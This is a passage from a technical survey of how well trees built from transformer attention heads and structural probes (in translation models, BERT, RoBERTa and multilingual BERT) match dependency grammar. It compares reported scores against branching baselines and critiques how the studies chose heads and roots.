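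The Chinese model's head leads by too much for luck to be the whole explanation, and it probably finds something beyond neighbouring words. But its score is little evidence about the other 335 heads, and someone with a new sentence and no gold trees would have had no way to know which head to use. A fairer procedure is to choose heads on one set of sentences and report their score on another. *Universal Dependencies according to BERT* (2020) comes closer to this by selecting heads on a separate development set before building trees, though it still uses the gold root.

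The tree scores also don't show clearly where in the encoder any syntax is. Raganato and Tiedemann report that lower layers learn more about syntax, mainly because a small decoder trained on each layer's output tagged parts of speech more accurately from the lower layers. For the German model, accuracy was 93.18% from the third layer and 87.83% from the last. Nine of the 16 heads that beat the right-branching tree are in the second and third layers, but the last layer has the highest average tree score over all its heads, 20.6, against 15.6 to 18.0 in the others. The survey *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020) concludes that the top layers of translation encoders are the most syntactic.

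Later papers summarise the result differently. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019), a report on the workshop, highlights "a significant amount of syntactic information" at each layer. Htut and colleagues write that the best score is not significantly higher than that of a right-branching tree. Limisiewicz and Mareček describe the trees as generally worse than that baseline but slightly better in a few heads. Their description is closest to the published scores.

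Ma, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *XLM-T*, state that the 2018 study proved that translation encoders learn some syntax. They used a similar procedure to compare two multilingual translation models, one trained from scratch and one that started from a pretrained encoder. They averaged the heads of each layer, supplied the gold root and reported the layer with the best average over ten languages. The mean UAS was 31.38 for the model trained from scratch and 32.81 for the other, and they took the difference as proof that the model with the pretrained encoder induces better trees.

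They gave no branching baseline. In English the two models scored 31.64 and 32.71, both below the 35.08 that Raganato and Tiedemann got from a right-branching tree, though the two studies may have used different test sentences. Without a baseline, it is unclear whether the difference between the models comes from stronger links between neighbouring words.

### Trees without a direction

Mareček and Rosa (2018) presented preliminary results at the same workshop in *Extracting Syntactic Trees from Transformer Encoder Self-Attentions*. They were concerned that the vector at each position in a deeper layer already mixes information from several tokens, so a weight of 0.7 on the position of "dog" in layer 4 is not a weight of 0.7 on the word itself. Building trees from single heads does not account for this difference.

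Their remedy was to trace attention back to the input. They used an English-to-German model with six encoder layers of 16 heads, and averaged the heads of each layer into one attention matrix Aₗ. A residual connection carries each position's own vector past the attention operation, so they added 1 to every weight on the diagonal. They then rescaled the rows to add up to 1 and multiplied the matrices through the layers:

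Âₗ = (Aₗ + I) / 2 and W = Â₆Â₅Â₄Â₃Â₂Â₁

Here I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. W(m, i) estimates how much input token i contributes to position m after the last layer. (This calculation later became known as attention rollout.)

The next step was a co-attention score for each pair of tokens:

c(i, j) = Σₘ W(m, i) · W(m, j)

The score for two tokens is high if the same positions attend to both. Unlike the product of mutual weights that Ravishankar and colleagues later used, it can be high even if the two tokens don't attend to each other.

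The invented matrix for "the dog barked" from the first section can stand in for a model with a single layer.

| Pair | Co-attention without the added 1 | Co-attention with the added 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "the" and "dog" | 0.26 | 0.315 |
| "dog" and "barked" | 0.28 | 0.320 |
| "the" and "barked" | 0.28 | 0.220 |

Adding 1 for the residual connection changes the heaviest tree, even though the attention weights stay the same. The tree links "the" to "dog" and "dog" to "barked", as the grammar does, whereas without the added 1 it links both "the" and "dog" to "barked". Choosing 1 assumes that a position's own vector and everything it takes in through attention count equally, which may not be true of a trained model.

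Co-attention scores are symmetric, so Mareček and Rosa could use Kruskal's algorithm, which builds undirected trees by considering the heaviest edges first. They also tried to build directed trees but report that they found no sensible way to make the scores asymmetric. Many of the relations seemed to them to have no clear direction and to be more general than a link between parent and child.

They applied the method to 42 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated English text, and judged the trees by eye. The trees bore "surprising similarities" to dependency trees. Many contained small, flat groups that linked a content word, such as a noun, directly to the function words around it. These groups connected to each other through their content words, or through commas, conjunctions and prepositions.

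This is weak evidence because the sample is small and there is no score or baseline. Mareček and Rosa also compared the trees with more than one annotation style, which makes it easier to find a resemblance. They likened the central content words to the Universal Dependencies style, and the connecting commas and conjunctions to the style of the Prague Dependency Treebank, a Czech collection.

In a follow-up, *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken*, Mareček and Rosa (2019) looked for phrases instead of links between words. They trained six models to translate between English, French and German and inspected the attention matrices. In about two thirds of the heads, runs of neighbouring positions all attended to the same token, and these runs often matched phrases. They treated each run as a candidate phrase, weighted it by how strongly its positions attended to the shared token, and combined the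 candidates from all 96 heads into the best nested structure for the sentence.

Mareček and Rosa called the 2018 dependency result "somewhat inconclusive" and their own clearly positive. They measured F1, which combines the share of extracted phrases that fit the reference tree with the share of reference phrases that fit the extracted one. Their scores were 6 to 13 points above the best baseline, with 32.8% against 26.8% in English. But the reference trees came from an automatic parser. The baselines were trees from an untrained model and balanced trees, which keep splitting the sentence into roughly equal parts. Mareček and Rosa describe the English reference trees as strongly right-branching, so a right-branching baseline, which they didn't include, would have been a harder test for English.

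Choosing heads improved the scores here as well. They added heads one at a time, each time keeping the one that most improved precision on the first 100 sentences, and F1 rose by 3 to 10 points. The final test covered all 1,000 sentences, including those 100. They warn that the improved figures are probably somewhat inflated and decline to draw strong conclusions from them.

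## Single and combined heads in BERT and RoBERTa

Researchers next examined models trained without translations. BERT learned from 3.3 billion tokens of English, mainly by predicting masked words. Htut and colleagues applied Raganato and Tiedemann's procedure to the large version of BERT and to RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was trained for longer on more text. Each model has 24 layers of 16 heads. The gold trees again came from the English PUD collection.

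### Strong single links, weak trees

Htut and colleagues extract links between words from every attention matrix in two ways. One method links each word to the word it attends to most. These links need not form a tree, so the method can detect a head that tracks only one grammatical relation. The other method builds a maximum spanning tree from the gold root, to look for a head that tracks the structure of the whole sentence. Both methods count a link as correct regardless of its direction.

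For the strongest-link method, they report the accuracy of the best head for each relation:

| Relation | BERT | RoBERTa | Fixed offset | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 96.3 | 74.4 | 56.7 | 12.6 |
| Object and verb | 86.4 | 69.3 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| Adjective and noun | 84.0 | 79.3 | 78.7 | 11.1 |
| Adverb and the word it modifies | 62.6 | 58.5 | 57.6 | 11.8 |
| Subject and verb | 60.7 | 50.2 | 40.4 | 16.8 |
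| Adverbial clause and main verb | 26.6 | 23.2 | 10.2 | 13.3 |

The fixed-offset baseline always guesses the most common distance between the two words in a relation. BERT's best heads more than double the baseline's score for objects and beat it by 20 points for subjects. For adjectives and adverbs they add only about 5 points, since word order alone predicts most of these relations. Choosing the best of 384 heads on the test sentences inflates the heads' scores, but choosing the same way from a BERT with random weights gives less than 17% for every relation in the table.

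The full trees score far above trees from random weights and in most cases above a right-branching tree, but Htut and colleagues don't consider the gain over the right-branching tree substantial. The attention trees were also given the gold root, which the right-branching tree didn't use. Htut and colleagues conclude that BERT and RoBERTa have specialist heads for particular relations, but no generalist head that parses whole sentences much better than a trivial baseline.

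Clark and colleagues found the same split in the base version of BERT, using Wall Street Journal articles. One head links determiners to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for a fixed offset, and another links objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0%. But the best head overall has a UAS of only 34.5%, compared with 26.3% for a right-branching baseline. Some heads that appear specialized also barely outperform a rule based on word position. For compound nouns, the best head scores 70.4%, while always choosing the next word scores 70.2%.

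### How a tree hides a specialist

A head can be excellent at identifying one relation and still produce a poor tree, because the algorithm must attach every word. Clark and colleagues saw that in the head that links objects to verbs, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. They suggest that this is a "no-op", a way for the head to do nothing when its function doesn't apply. In support, they calculated that from layer 5 onwards, small changes in attention to the separator would hardly change BERT's prediction error.

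Deleting the separator before building the tree leaves these words with only scraps of attention, and the scraps decide where they go. An invented object head for "the dog chased a cat" might look like this after the deletion:

| Attending word | the | dog | chased | a | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | – | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| dog | 0.02 | – | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| chased | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | 0.02 | 0.02 |
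| a | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | – | 0.01 |
| cat | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.03 | – |

With "chased" as the root and the attended word as the parent, the tree correctly places "cat" under "chased". The other three links have weights of 0.03 or 0.04 and are all wrong, so the UUAS is 25% even though the head linked the object to its verb correctly. The score is even lower in longer sentences. In a 20-word sentence with one object, the correct link is one of 19, and if the other 18 are no better than random, the tree recovers about 15% of the gold links. This is less than half of what linking neighbouring words achieves in English.

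If the attending word is treated as the parent, as Htut and colleagues describe, the tree can lose even the correct link. "Chased" is the root and has no parent, so the tree can't use any weight in its column, including the 0.85 from "cat". The heaviest tree then runs from "chased" to "the", "a", "dog" and "cat" in turn, and contains no gold links. A verb that isn't the root can keep one of the words that attend to it as its parent, but if its subject and object both attend to it, the tree loses one of those links.

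This convention suits heads in which the verb attends to its subject or object. Such heads also exist, which may be why the trees of Htut and colleagues still beat the baselines by a large margin for subjects and objects. They don't beat the fixed offset for adjectives or adverbs. The weak overall scores therefore show that no head produces good trees under this procedure, and another edge convention might have raised some scores.

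The convention may also help to explain an odd result for RoBERTa. Htut and colleagues compared both methods on subject, object, adverb and adjective relations. Among the trained models, RoBERTa did worst with the strongest-link method and best with the trees, which they call surprising but don't explain. RoBERTa may have heads in which a verb divides its attention between its subject and its object. The strongest-link method keeps only one of these links, whereas a tree with the attending word as parent can keep both. Htut and colleagues don't report a test that would confirm this.

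They also checked whether further training changes what the heads link. They trained one copy of BERT further on CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and another on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The scores for whole trees changed little in either copy, and the CoLA copy's scores for single relations also changed little. In the MNLI copy, accuracy rose from 26.6% to 34.5% for adverbial clauses and from 48.1% to 63.0% for clauses that act as subjects, but fell slightly for most shorter links.

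Htut and colleagues take this as a sign that training on meaning encourages longer links. The second increase is weak evidence because the test sentences probably contain only 27 clausal subjects, as all the published scores for them are multiples of 1/27. The increase would then amount to four more correct links. A version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters already scores 55.6% on clausal subjects without extra training.

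### What heads specialise in

Heads specialise in more than grammar. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) sorted the heads of translation encoders into three types. A positional head gives its largest weight to the same relative position, such as the next word, at least 90% of the time. A syntactic head finds a particular grammatical relation at least 10% more accurately than choosing the word at a fixed offset does. The third type attends mostly to the rarest words in the sentence, and every model they examined had one such head in its first layer.

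An attention tree turns each of these patterns into a parse. A positional head gives a branching tree, and a rare-word head gives something close to a star with the rarest word at its centre. BERT also has a head that links mentions of the same person or thing. Clark and colleagues found that, for 65% of mentions, this head puts its largest weight on an earlier mention. A tree from this head would contain meaningful links that count as errors when scored against a gold tree.

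Voita and colleagues then removed heads to see which ones mattered for translation. They multiplied each head's output by a learned gate and trained the model with a penalty for every gate that stayed open. In an English-to-Russian model, they could remove 38 of the 48 encoder heads and lose only 0.15 BLEU, and the positional and syntactic heads were removed last. Averaging all heads equally would therefore give most of the weight to heads that can be removed with little effect on this model's translation quality.

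### Learning how much to trust each head

If each head knows only part of the grammar, a better tree needs several heads. Clark and colleagues trained a classifier to combine all 144 heads of BERT-base. The probability that word i is the parent of word j is

p(i | j) ∝ exp( Σₖ [wₖ Aₖ(i, j) + uₖ Aₖ(j, i)] )

Here Aₖ is the attention matrix of head k, wₖ weights the attention from the parent to the dependent in that head, and uₖ weights the attention from the dependent to the parent. BERT stays unchanged, so the classifier learns only 288 weights from annotated sentences.

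A second version computes the head weights for each pair of words from their GloVe vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that reflect how people generally use each word. For example, it can put most of the weight for "the" and "cat" on the head that links determiners to nouns.

| Input to the classifier | UAS (%) |
|---|---|
| Right-branching baseline | 26 |
| Attention of a BERT with mostly random weights, with word vectors | 30 |
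| Word vectors and distance between the words, without attention | 58 |
| BERT's attention | 61 |
| BERT's attention with word vectors | 77 |

Attention alone beats the combination of word vectors and distances by only 3 points, but this is still notable because the attention-only classifier receives neither directly. The 19-point gap between 58 and 77 is the clearest evidence that BERT's attention adds a good deal to the information in the words and their distance.

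Clark and colleagues infer from these results that BERT's attention represents English syntax fairly thoroughly. Htut and colleagues write that analysing attention weights directly may not reveal much of BERT's syntactic knowledge. These conclusions are compatible because the information is in the attention matrices, but no single matrix has enough of it, and the classifier needed a large set of gold trees to learn how to combine them.

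### Choosing a few heads for each relation

*Universal Dependencies according to BERT* describes a method that needs much less annotation. It uses gold or automatic parses only to choose heads, and doesn't train any weights. It works as follows:

1. For each relation and each direction of attention, rank the heads by how often their strongest link finds the relation in a set of selection sentences. Average the matrices of up to four heads, keeping a head only if it makes the average more accurate.
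2. Merge the matrices for the two directions with a weighted geometric mean, so that a pair of words scores high only if both directions support the link.
3. For each pair of words, keep the highest score from any relation and record which relation it was.
4. Fix the gold root, run the Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm, and label each link with its recorded relation.

The last step gives each link a grammatical label, so the trees also have a labelled attachment score (LAS), the percentage of words with both the correct parent and the correct label. On the English PUD sentences, BERT-base reached a UAS of 52.0%, compared with 35.5% for a right-branching tree with the gold root. Its LAS was 21.7%, so fewer than half of the correctly attached words also had the correct label.

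Leaving out parts of the method shows where the improvement comes from:

| Heads per average | Separate averages for each relation | Different heads used | Selection sentences | UAS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 2 | 1,000 | 36.0 |
| 1 | yes | 15 | 1,000 | 37.4 |
| 4 | yes | 36 | 20 | 43.6 |
| 4 | no | 8 | 1,000 | 51.2 |
| 4 | yes | 48 | 1,000 | 52.0 |

For comparison, Raganato and Tiedemann's method gives 37.2% for the best single head of the same model. Using 15 specialist heads, one for each relation and direction, hardly improves on that. Averaging four heads adds about 15 points, and eight heads in total do almost as well as 48.

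This result complicates the view that each relation has one specialist head. Different heads seem to handle different cases of the same relation. For adjectives, one head finds the noun if it is at most two positions away, and another finds it if it is farther away, so averaging the two covers both cases. Some heads also handle several relations, which may be why so few heads are enough. An average over well-chosen heads can therefore reveal structure that the separate matrices don't.

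The method uses a small amount of supervision. For English, the selection sentences were 1,000 sentences from European Parliament debates, annotated by a parser trained on gold trees. Even with only 20 selection sentences, the method beats the right-branching tree by 8 points.

### Averaging over substitute words

*Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax* (Jian and Reddy, 2022) averages over sentences instead of choosing heads. Their idea is that grammatical links stay the same when one word replaces another of the same kind. For example, "figured" or "knew" can replace "thought" in "just thought you'd like to know" without changing the structure. Links that reflect the meaning of a particular word are less likely to stay the same.

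They use BERT itself to suggest up to ten substitutes for a word, and a part-of-speech tagger to keep only those of the same class. They then run each resulting sentence through BERT. Row i of the combined matrix is the average of row i over the sentences in which word i is replaced. In their main experiment, they also average all the heads of a layer. They build an undirected maximum spanning tree from the result with Prim's algorithm, so they need no root.

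On the English PUD sentences, UUAS rises steadily from 44.3% for the original sentence alone to 46.4% with ten substitutes per word. The gain is small, and part of it depends on the choice of layer. Jian and Reddy chose layer 10 because substitution helped most there on a separate set of annotated sentences. Layer 6 already scores 44.8% without substitutes.

The gain is larger for sentences in which the noun closest to the verb is not its subject. In "the pilot that the minister likes cooks", the subject of "cooks" is "pilot", although "minister" is closer. Jian and Reddy tested 1,000 sentences from two templates and counted the tree as correct if it linked the verb to the subject noun or to that noun's determiner. Using ten substitutes raised the share of correct links from 71.1% to 79.5% for sentences like this one, and from 54.7% to 63.0% for sentences like "the customer that hates the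 skater swims".

The style of the gold trees matters more than the substitutes do. Universal Dependencies usually makes content words the parents of function words, whereas a related scheme, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies, often does the reverse. The same trees score 46.4% against the first scheme and 59.0% against the second, so a low score may partly reflect a difference in how the schemes draw trees. *Universal Dependencies according to BERT* also reports that BERT's attention resembles the surface-syntactic scheme for some constructions. However, Jian and Reddy cite a study by Kulmizev and colleagues that used a trained probe on BERT and found the opposite preference.

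Jian and Reddy also used their averaged matrices in the method that chooses heads for each relation. In their run of that method, three substitutes per word raised the UAS from 52.8% to 54.5% and the LAS from 22.5% to 26.3%. With five substitutes, the LAS fell to 22%. They left out the part-of-speech tagger in this experiment, and English has few determiners, so BERT ran out of suitable substitutes for determiners.

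| Method | Supervision | Test sentences | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, attention only | Gold trees for training | Wall Street Journal | 61 UAS |
| Clark and colleagues, with word vectors | Gold trees for training | Wall Street Journal | 77 UAS |
| *Universal Dependencies according to BERT* | 1,000 automatic parses to choose heads; gold root of each test sentence | PUD | 52.0 UAS |
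| Jian and Reddy, layer average | Part-of-speech tagger; annotated sentences to choose the layer | PUD | 46.4 UUAS |
| Jian and Reddy, with chosen heads | 1,000 automatic parses to choose heads; gold root of each test sentence | PUD | 54.5 UAS |

The scores can't be ranked directly because the test sentences and measures differ. Even so, the methods that learn from gold trees score highest, but their scores partly reflect what the classifier learned from the annotation.

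### Trees from hidden states

The same concern applies more strongly to another way of getting trees from a model, which doesn't use attention weights at all. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, start from the vector hᵢ that the model computes for each word at some layer. They look for a matrix B that makes distances between these vectors match distances in the gold tree:

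d(i, j)² = (hᵢ − hⱼ)ᵀ BᵀB (hᵢ − hⱼ)

Training adjusts B until d(i, j)² is close to the number of links between words i and j in the gold tree. For a new sentence, the probe computes this distance for every pair of words and builds the *minimum* spanning tree, because a smaller distance means a closer relation. The tree's links have no direction, but a second matrix can estimate each word's depth and so identify the root.

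The probe's best trees are much closer to the gold trees than trees from single attention heads are. Limisiewicz and Mareček report a score of 82.5% for layer 15 of BERT-large on the Wall Street Journal sentences, ignoring direction and punctuation. Clark and colleagues compared the probe with their own classifier and inferred that BERT's vectors contain little more syntactic information than its attention does. They acknowledge that the scores aren't directly comparable, since the probe uses a single layer and produces undirected trees.

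It is hard to say how much of the structure comes from the model and how much from the structural probe's matrix B. Probes and parsers both learn to predict trees from annotated data, and *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) describes the researcher's intent as the main difference between them. Researchers usually keep probes small to limit how much grammar they can learn themselves. Yet in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020), an equally small parser recovered more gold links than the structural probe in seven of nine languages, so the probe's score isn't an upper limit on what the vectors contain. Building a tree from a single attention head almost entirely avoids the problem of separating the model's structure from the probe's, because this method uses gold trees only to choose the head and identify the root word.

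Researchers have recently asked whether probes on larger models detect grammar or mostly detect words that are close together. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained probes on BERT-large and two causal models from 2023, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, and tested the probes on 80,000 sentences generated from templates. Accuracy fell with the distance between linked words and with the depth of the link in the syntax tree, but the predictability of the words had little effect.

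In sentences such as "the mouse quickly and silently moves", adverbs separate the subject from the verb without adding another noun. A distance of three words lowered the accuracy of the subject–verb link by about 40 percentage points. A single prepositional phrase also caused errors. In "the mouse by the cat moves", the probes tended to link "moves" to "cat", and wrong parses outnumbered correct ones. BERT-large made this error somewhat less often than the causal models.

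Despite these errors, the probes recovered gold links far more accurately than did distances between the untrained vectors or a word-distance baseline. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the bias may come partly from the training sentences, where most linked words are neighbours. It could also come from the models, or from a structure in the vectors that a linear map such as B can't capture.

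In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately probes recover each of 42 grammatical relations in five models, from BERT-base to GPT-J-6B, a causal model with 6 billion parameters. In all five, accuracy dropped steeply over the first few words of distance between the related words, then almost levelled off. For BERT-base, three properties of a relation explained 74% of the variation in accuracy: the average distance between its words (on a logarithmic scale), the spread of those distances, and the variety of words that can be the parent.

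Their regression implies that a relation whose words are typically twice as far apart scores about 17 points lower, if the other two properties stay the same. Greater variety among the parent words also goes with lower accuracy, which Vigneaux and colleagues interpret as a limit on how abstractly the models represent grammar. Accuracy for negation falls almost exactly in line with the logarithm of distance, but accuracy for clauses that serve as the object of a verb departs strongly from that pattern.

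Probe distances also seem to depend on more than the distance between words. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) compares the subject and verb of an embedded clause across clause types. The two words are adjacent in both clauses with a finite verb and clauses with a bare verb form, and the number of links between them in the dependency tree is the same, but the probe places them closer together in the finite clauses. The ordering across clause types held in all 13 models when the main verb stayed the same, so neither word distance nor the choice of main verb can explain it.

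## Multilingual BERT before and after training as a parser

English is a favourable test case for attention trees because its rigid word order lets a head find many grammatical links by position alone. Ravishankar and colleagues therefore tested multilingual BERT (mBERT), which was pretrained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages and has 144 heads, like BERT-base. They built trees from each head in 18 languages and compared them with gold trees from the PUD collection, which has the same 1,000 sentences in every language. They then trained mBERT as a dependency parser and built the trees again.

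### Multiplying the two directions

Because heads differ in which end of a link attends to the other, Ravishankar and colleagues score each pair of tokens by the product of its two weights:

S(i, j) = A(i, j) · A(j, i)

They liken this product to a joint probability. If we sampled one token from i's attention distribution and, independently, one from j's, S(i, j) would be the probability of drawing j from the first and i from the second. They cite as a precedent *Universal Dependencies according to BERT*, which also merges the two directions.

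A link that is strong in only one direction can still have a large enough product to stay in the tree. In the object head invented in the previous section, the attention weight from "cat" to "chased" is 0.85, and the weight from "chased" to "cat" is 0.02. Their product is 0.017, about 20 times the next highest, so the link stays in the tree. It would drop out if the weight from the verb were close to zero. Weights of 0.90 and 0.001 have a product of 0.0009, which is less than the 0.0025 for two words with weights of only 0.05 in each direction.

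### Why the root no longer matters

Ravishankar and colleagues ran the Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm on these products, but S(i, j) equals S(j, i), so the direction of a link has no effect on its weight. The textbook chapter *Branchings* points out that, for any undirected spanning tree and any choice of root, exactly one arborescence has the same links, all pointing away from the root. Its weight is the sum of S over those links, whichever token is the root. In "the dog barked", the best tree weighs 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.45 from all three roots.

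The directed algorithm therefore returns the ordinary undirected maximum spanning tree with a direction added to each edge. UUAS ignores direction, so a gold root does not raise these scores, unlike those of Raganato and Tiedemann.

The exact sizes of the products don't matter either. The greedy search that suffices for undirected trees only compares which of two links is heavier, so any change that preserves the order of the weights preserves the tree. Princeton University's *Precept 3* (2018), a set of exercises for an algorithms course, includes an exercise to prove that a spanning tree with the smallest sum of positive weights also has the smallest product and the smallest sum of squares. The same holds for maximum trees, so adding the link weights and multiplying them now give the same result. Replacing each product by its square root, the unweighted geometric mean, also leaves the tree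 unchanged.

Temperature can still change the tree, because it can change the order. In terms of the scores before the softmax,

log S(i, j) = s(i, j) + s(j, i) − cᵢ − cⱼ

so the tree's total log weight loses a token's constant once for each of its links. Dividing the scores by a temperature changes these constants by different amounts.

Rescaling the rows after deleting BERT's markers can change the tree for a similar reason. Suppose "dog" gives 80% of its attention to the separator and divides the rest among the words in the same proportions as before. Without rescaling, its products with "the" and "barked" fall from 0.21 and 0.24 to 0.042 and 0.048. The product for "the" and "barked" stays at 0.08, so the tree links those two words and the UUAS drops from 100% to 50%. Ravishankar and colleagues mention no rescaling. In their trees, words that attend mostly to a marker may therefore tend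 to have few links.

### Results in 18 languages

Except for the adjacent-word baseline, each score in the table comes from the best head for its language. Ravishankar and colleagues picked the best heads separately before and after the parser training.

| Language | Adjacent words (UUAS, %) | Pretrained mBERT | Best pretrained head | After parser training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 40 | 53 | layer 10, head 8 | 78 |
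| English | 36 | 47 | layer 10, head 8 | 71 |
| Hindi | 46 | 48 | layer 2, head 3 | 72 |
| Italian | 40 | 41 | layer 6, head 4 | 58 |
| Korean | 55 | 64 | layer 9, head 2 | 64 |
| Turkish | 52 | 55 | layer 3, head 8 | 55 |
| French | 40 | 41 | layer 2, head 3 | 45 |
| Japanese | 43 | 45 | layer 2, head 3 | 42 |
| Chinese | 41 | 42 | layer 2, head 3 | 38 |
| Average of all 18 | 43 | 49 | – | 66 |

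Before multilingual BERT is trained as a parser, its best head for each language beats that language's baseline, and Ravishankar and colleagues infer that attention regularly captures some structure beyond word order. The strongest support is that head 8 in layer 10 is the best of the 144 heads in seven languages (Czech, German, English, Finnish, Polish, Russian and Swedish), where it beats the baselines by 6 to 13 points. The same head would rarely come out best in seven languages by chance, although the tests aren't fully independent because they use translations of the same sentences.

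The evidence is much weaker elsewhere. In French, Italian and Chinese the lead is only one point, which could come from choosing the best of 144 heads on the test sentences. Head 3 in layer 2 scores highest in four languages, but only one or two points above the baseline in each. It probably links mostly neighbouring words.

Here too, a head can score low on whole trees but do well on one type of link. Hindi usually puts the object between the subject and the verb, so guessing the subject at a fixed distance from its verb works only 10% of the time. Head 9 in layer 3 recovers 52% of Hindi subject-verb links. The same head recovers 60% in English, where the best fixed distance gives 39%.

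Ravishankar and colleagues tentatively attribute the Chinese and Japanese results to how mBERT tokenizes text. Chinese characters, which Japanese also uses, each become a separate token, so some heads may be used to combine characters into words. Merging these tokens could also distort the attention matrices. The paper first describes this merging as summing columns and averaging rows, but later as taking the maximum over rows and averaging columns.

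They found no explanation for the French and Italian results. *Universal Dependencies according to BERT*, however, combined several mBERT heads and reached a UAS of 48.3% in French, compared with 34.7% for the better branching baseline. In Korean, it scored only 28.8%, against a baseline of 49.3%. The two studies used different measures, and only the second supplied the gold root, but the contrast suggests that success in a given language depends heavily on the method.

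### Ranking models by their best tree

In *More Room for Language*, Samuel, Charpentier and Wold (2024) used the same product of weights to compare models. They built undirected trees with Borůvka's algorithm, a greedy method from 1926, instead of using the directed algorithm.

They studied retrieval, in which a model looks up relevant text while it learns. To simulate a perfect search, they trained masked language models with a paraphrase of each passage available, then removed the paraphrases and tested the language models alone. They expected these models to store fewer facts and have more room for grammar. As a second measure of grammar, they trained a linear probe to predict labelled dependency trees from the models' vectors.

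| Model | Heads | Best-head UUAS, without → with retrieval (%) | Probe LAS, without → with retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 36 | 45.5 → 49.2 | 63.3 → 63.6 |
| 28 million parameters | 72 | 49.7 → 50.4 | 71.2 → 71.7 |
| 98 million parameters | 144 | 48.0 → 51.8 | 78.1 → 80.2 |
| BERT-base, cased | 144 | 45.1 | 82.0 |

Retrieval raises both scores at every size, which fits the hypothesis. Samuel and colleagues add that the linguistic advantage grows with model size, but the tree scores don't follow that pattern, with gains of 3.7, 0.7 and 3.8 points. They trained only one model per setting, so the smallest gain could be due to chance.

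Ranking models by tree score has limits. BERT-base has the lowest tree score in the table but the highest probe score, and it is also the best at preferring grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones.

### Training mBERT to parse

The parser that Ravishankar and colleagues placed on top of mBERT computes two vectors from each word's final vector, one representing the word as a parent and the other as a dependent. It scores every possible link by comparing a parent vector with a dependent vector, much as an attention head compares keys with queries. Training adjusts both mBERT and the parser to improve these scores, but it doesn't directly push the attention matrices inside mBERT to resemble trees.

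After multilingual BERT was trained as a parser, its attention weights resembled parse trees more closely in most languages. The best English head rose from 47% to 71% and the best Czech head from 53% to 78%. The gains appeared only from layer 7 upwards. In French, the best score rose by only 4 points, to 45%. French grammar is an unlikely cause, because the best score reached 77% in Spanish and 76% in Portuguese. In Japanese and Chinese, the best score fell below the adjacent-word baseline. Ravishankar and colleagues suggest that training on all the languages together may penalise a language whose annotation differs from the rest.

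The attention trees behind these gains might be worse on new text, because the team built them from the same PUD sentences on which it had trained the parser for 20 passes. mBERT had therefore already learned from the gold trees used to score its attention. The team tested the parser's own output on separate sentences.

### Training one component at a time

To find out which parts of mBERT produce the trees, Ravishankar and colleagues repeated the training with most of the network frozen, updating only the parser and one kind of mBERT parameter each time. The averages below are calculated from their published scores.

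| Part of mBERT that learns | English (UUAS, %) | Average of 18 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (pretrained mBERT) | 47 | 49 |
| Keys | 53 | 55 |
| Dense layers | 60 | 60 |
| Values | 64 | 64 |
| Keys and queries | 65 | 63 |
| Queries | 66 | 63 |
| Everything | 71 | 66 |

The dense layers are the ordinary neural network layers that process a token's vector after the heads have combined the values. The paper's explanation reverses the usual roles of keys and queries, assigning keys to the attending tokens and queries to the tokens that receive attention. If the labels in the results follow the standard definitions instead, as seems likely, changing how tokens attend helps more than changing how they attract attention.

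Ravishankar and colleagues were surprised that training the values worked so well, since attention weights come from queries and keys. But new value matrices change the vectors that a layer passes on, and the next layer computes its queries and keys from those vectors. Training only the values can therefore change the attention matrices of every layer except the first.

The paper concludes that value vectors are the best aligned with syntax. This conclusion rests mainly on results from the top layer and on averages over all heads, which hardly changed when the keys and queries were trained. When measured by the best single head, values score less than a point higher than queries on average, and queries score higher in five languages, including English. The experiment also shows only which parts can lead to tree-like attention when trained, not where the original model represents grammar.

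### Whether the pretrained model uses its trees

Ravishankar and colleagues designed the parser training partly as a response to the dispute over whether attention explains a model's predictions. They reasoned that if a model trained to produce trees still had none in its attention, it would have to store syntax less transparently. The trees did appear, and they conclude that attention heads can represent syntax in a form that is readable without a probe. They leave open which parameters are best suited to the task.

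For most of the languages, the result supports that conclusion about what attention can do. It is weak evidence of how mBERT uses attention before parser training, because that training changed the attention matrices being studied. Kondratyuk and Straka (2019) trained a similar parser in *75 Languages, 1 Model* and made a stronger claim. They described its output trees as highly correlated with the dependencies in its attention, and took this as a sign that pretraining gives attention a strong bias towards syntax. But a correlation after parser training doesn't show how much pretraining contributed.

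Ravishankar and colleagues also trained a parser on top of a fully frozen mBERT, and the result suggests that parsing doesn't require good attention trees. On separate test sentences, this parser attached words about as accurately as the other versions did, although the attention matrices were still those of the pretrained model, whose best English tree score is 47%. The parser could evidently get the structure from mBERT's vectors.

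In *Schrödinger's Tree* (2021), two members of the team, Kulmizev and Nivre, later surveyed studies of syntax in language models. They found many conflicting conclusions, which they blame partly on a failure to state what each study is testing.

To test whether a model uses a syntactic pattern, researchers have to change the pattern. Timkey and Linzen (2026) did this in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* with four heads in GPT-2 small that attend from verbs to their subjects. In sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", they forced these heads to attend only to "bed". The model's average score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 means that it continues as if "flower" were the only noun and 0 means that it continues as if "bed" were. The model still favoured words that suit a flower, so most of its information about the subject must have reached the prediction by other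 routes.

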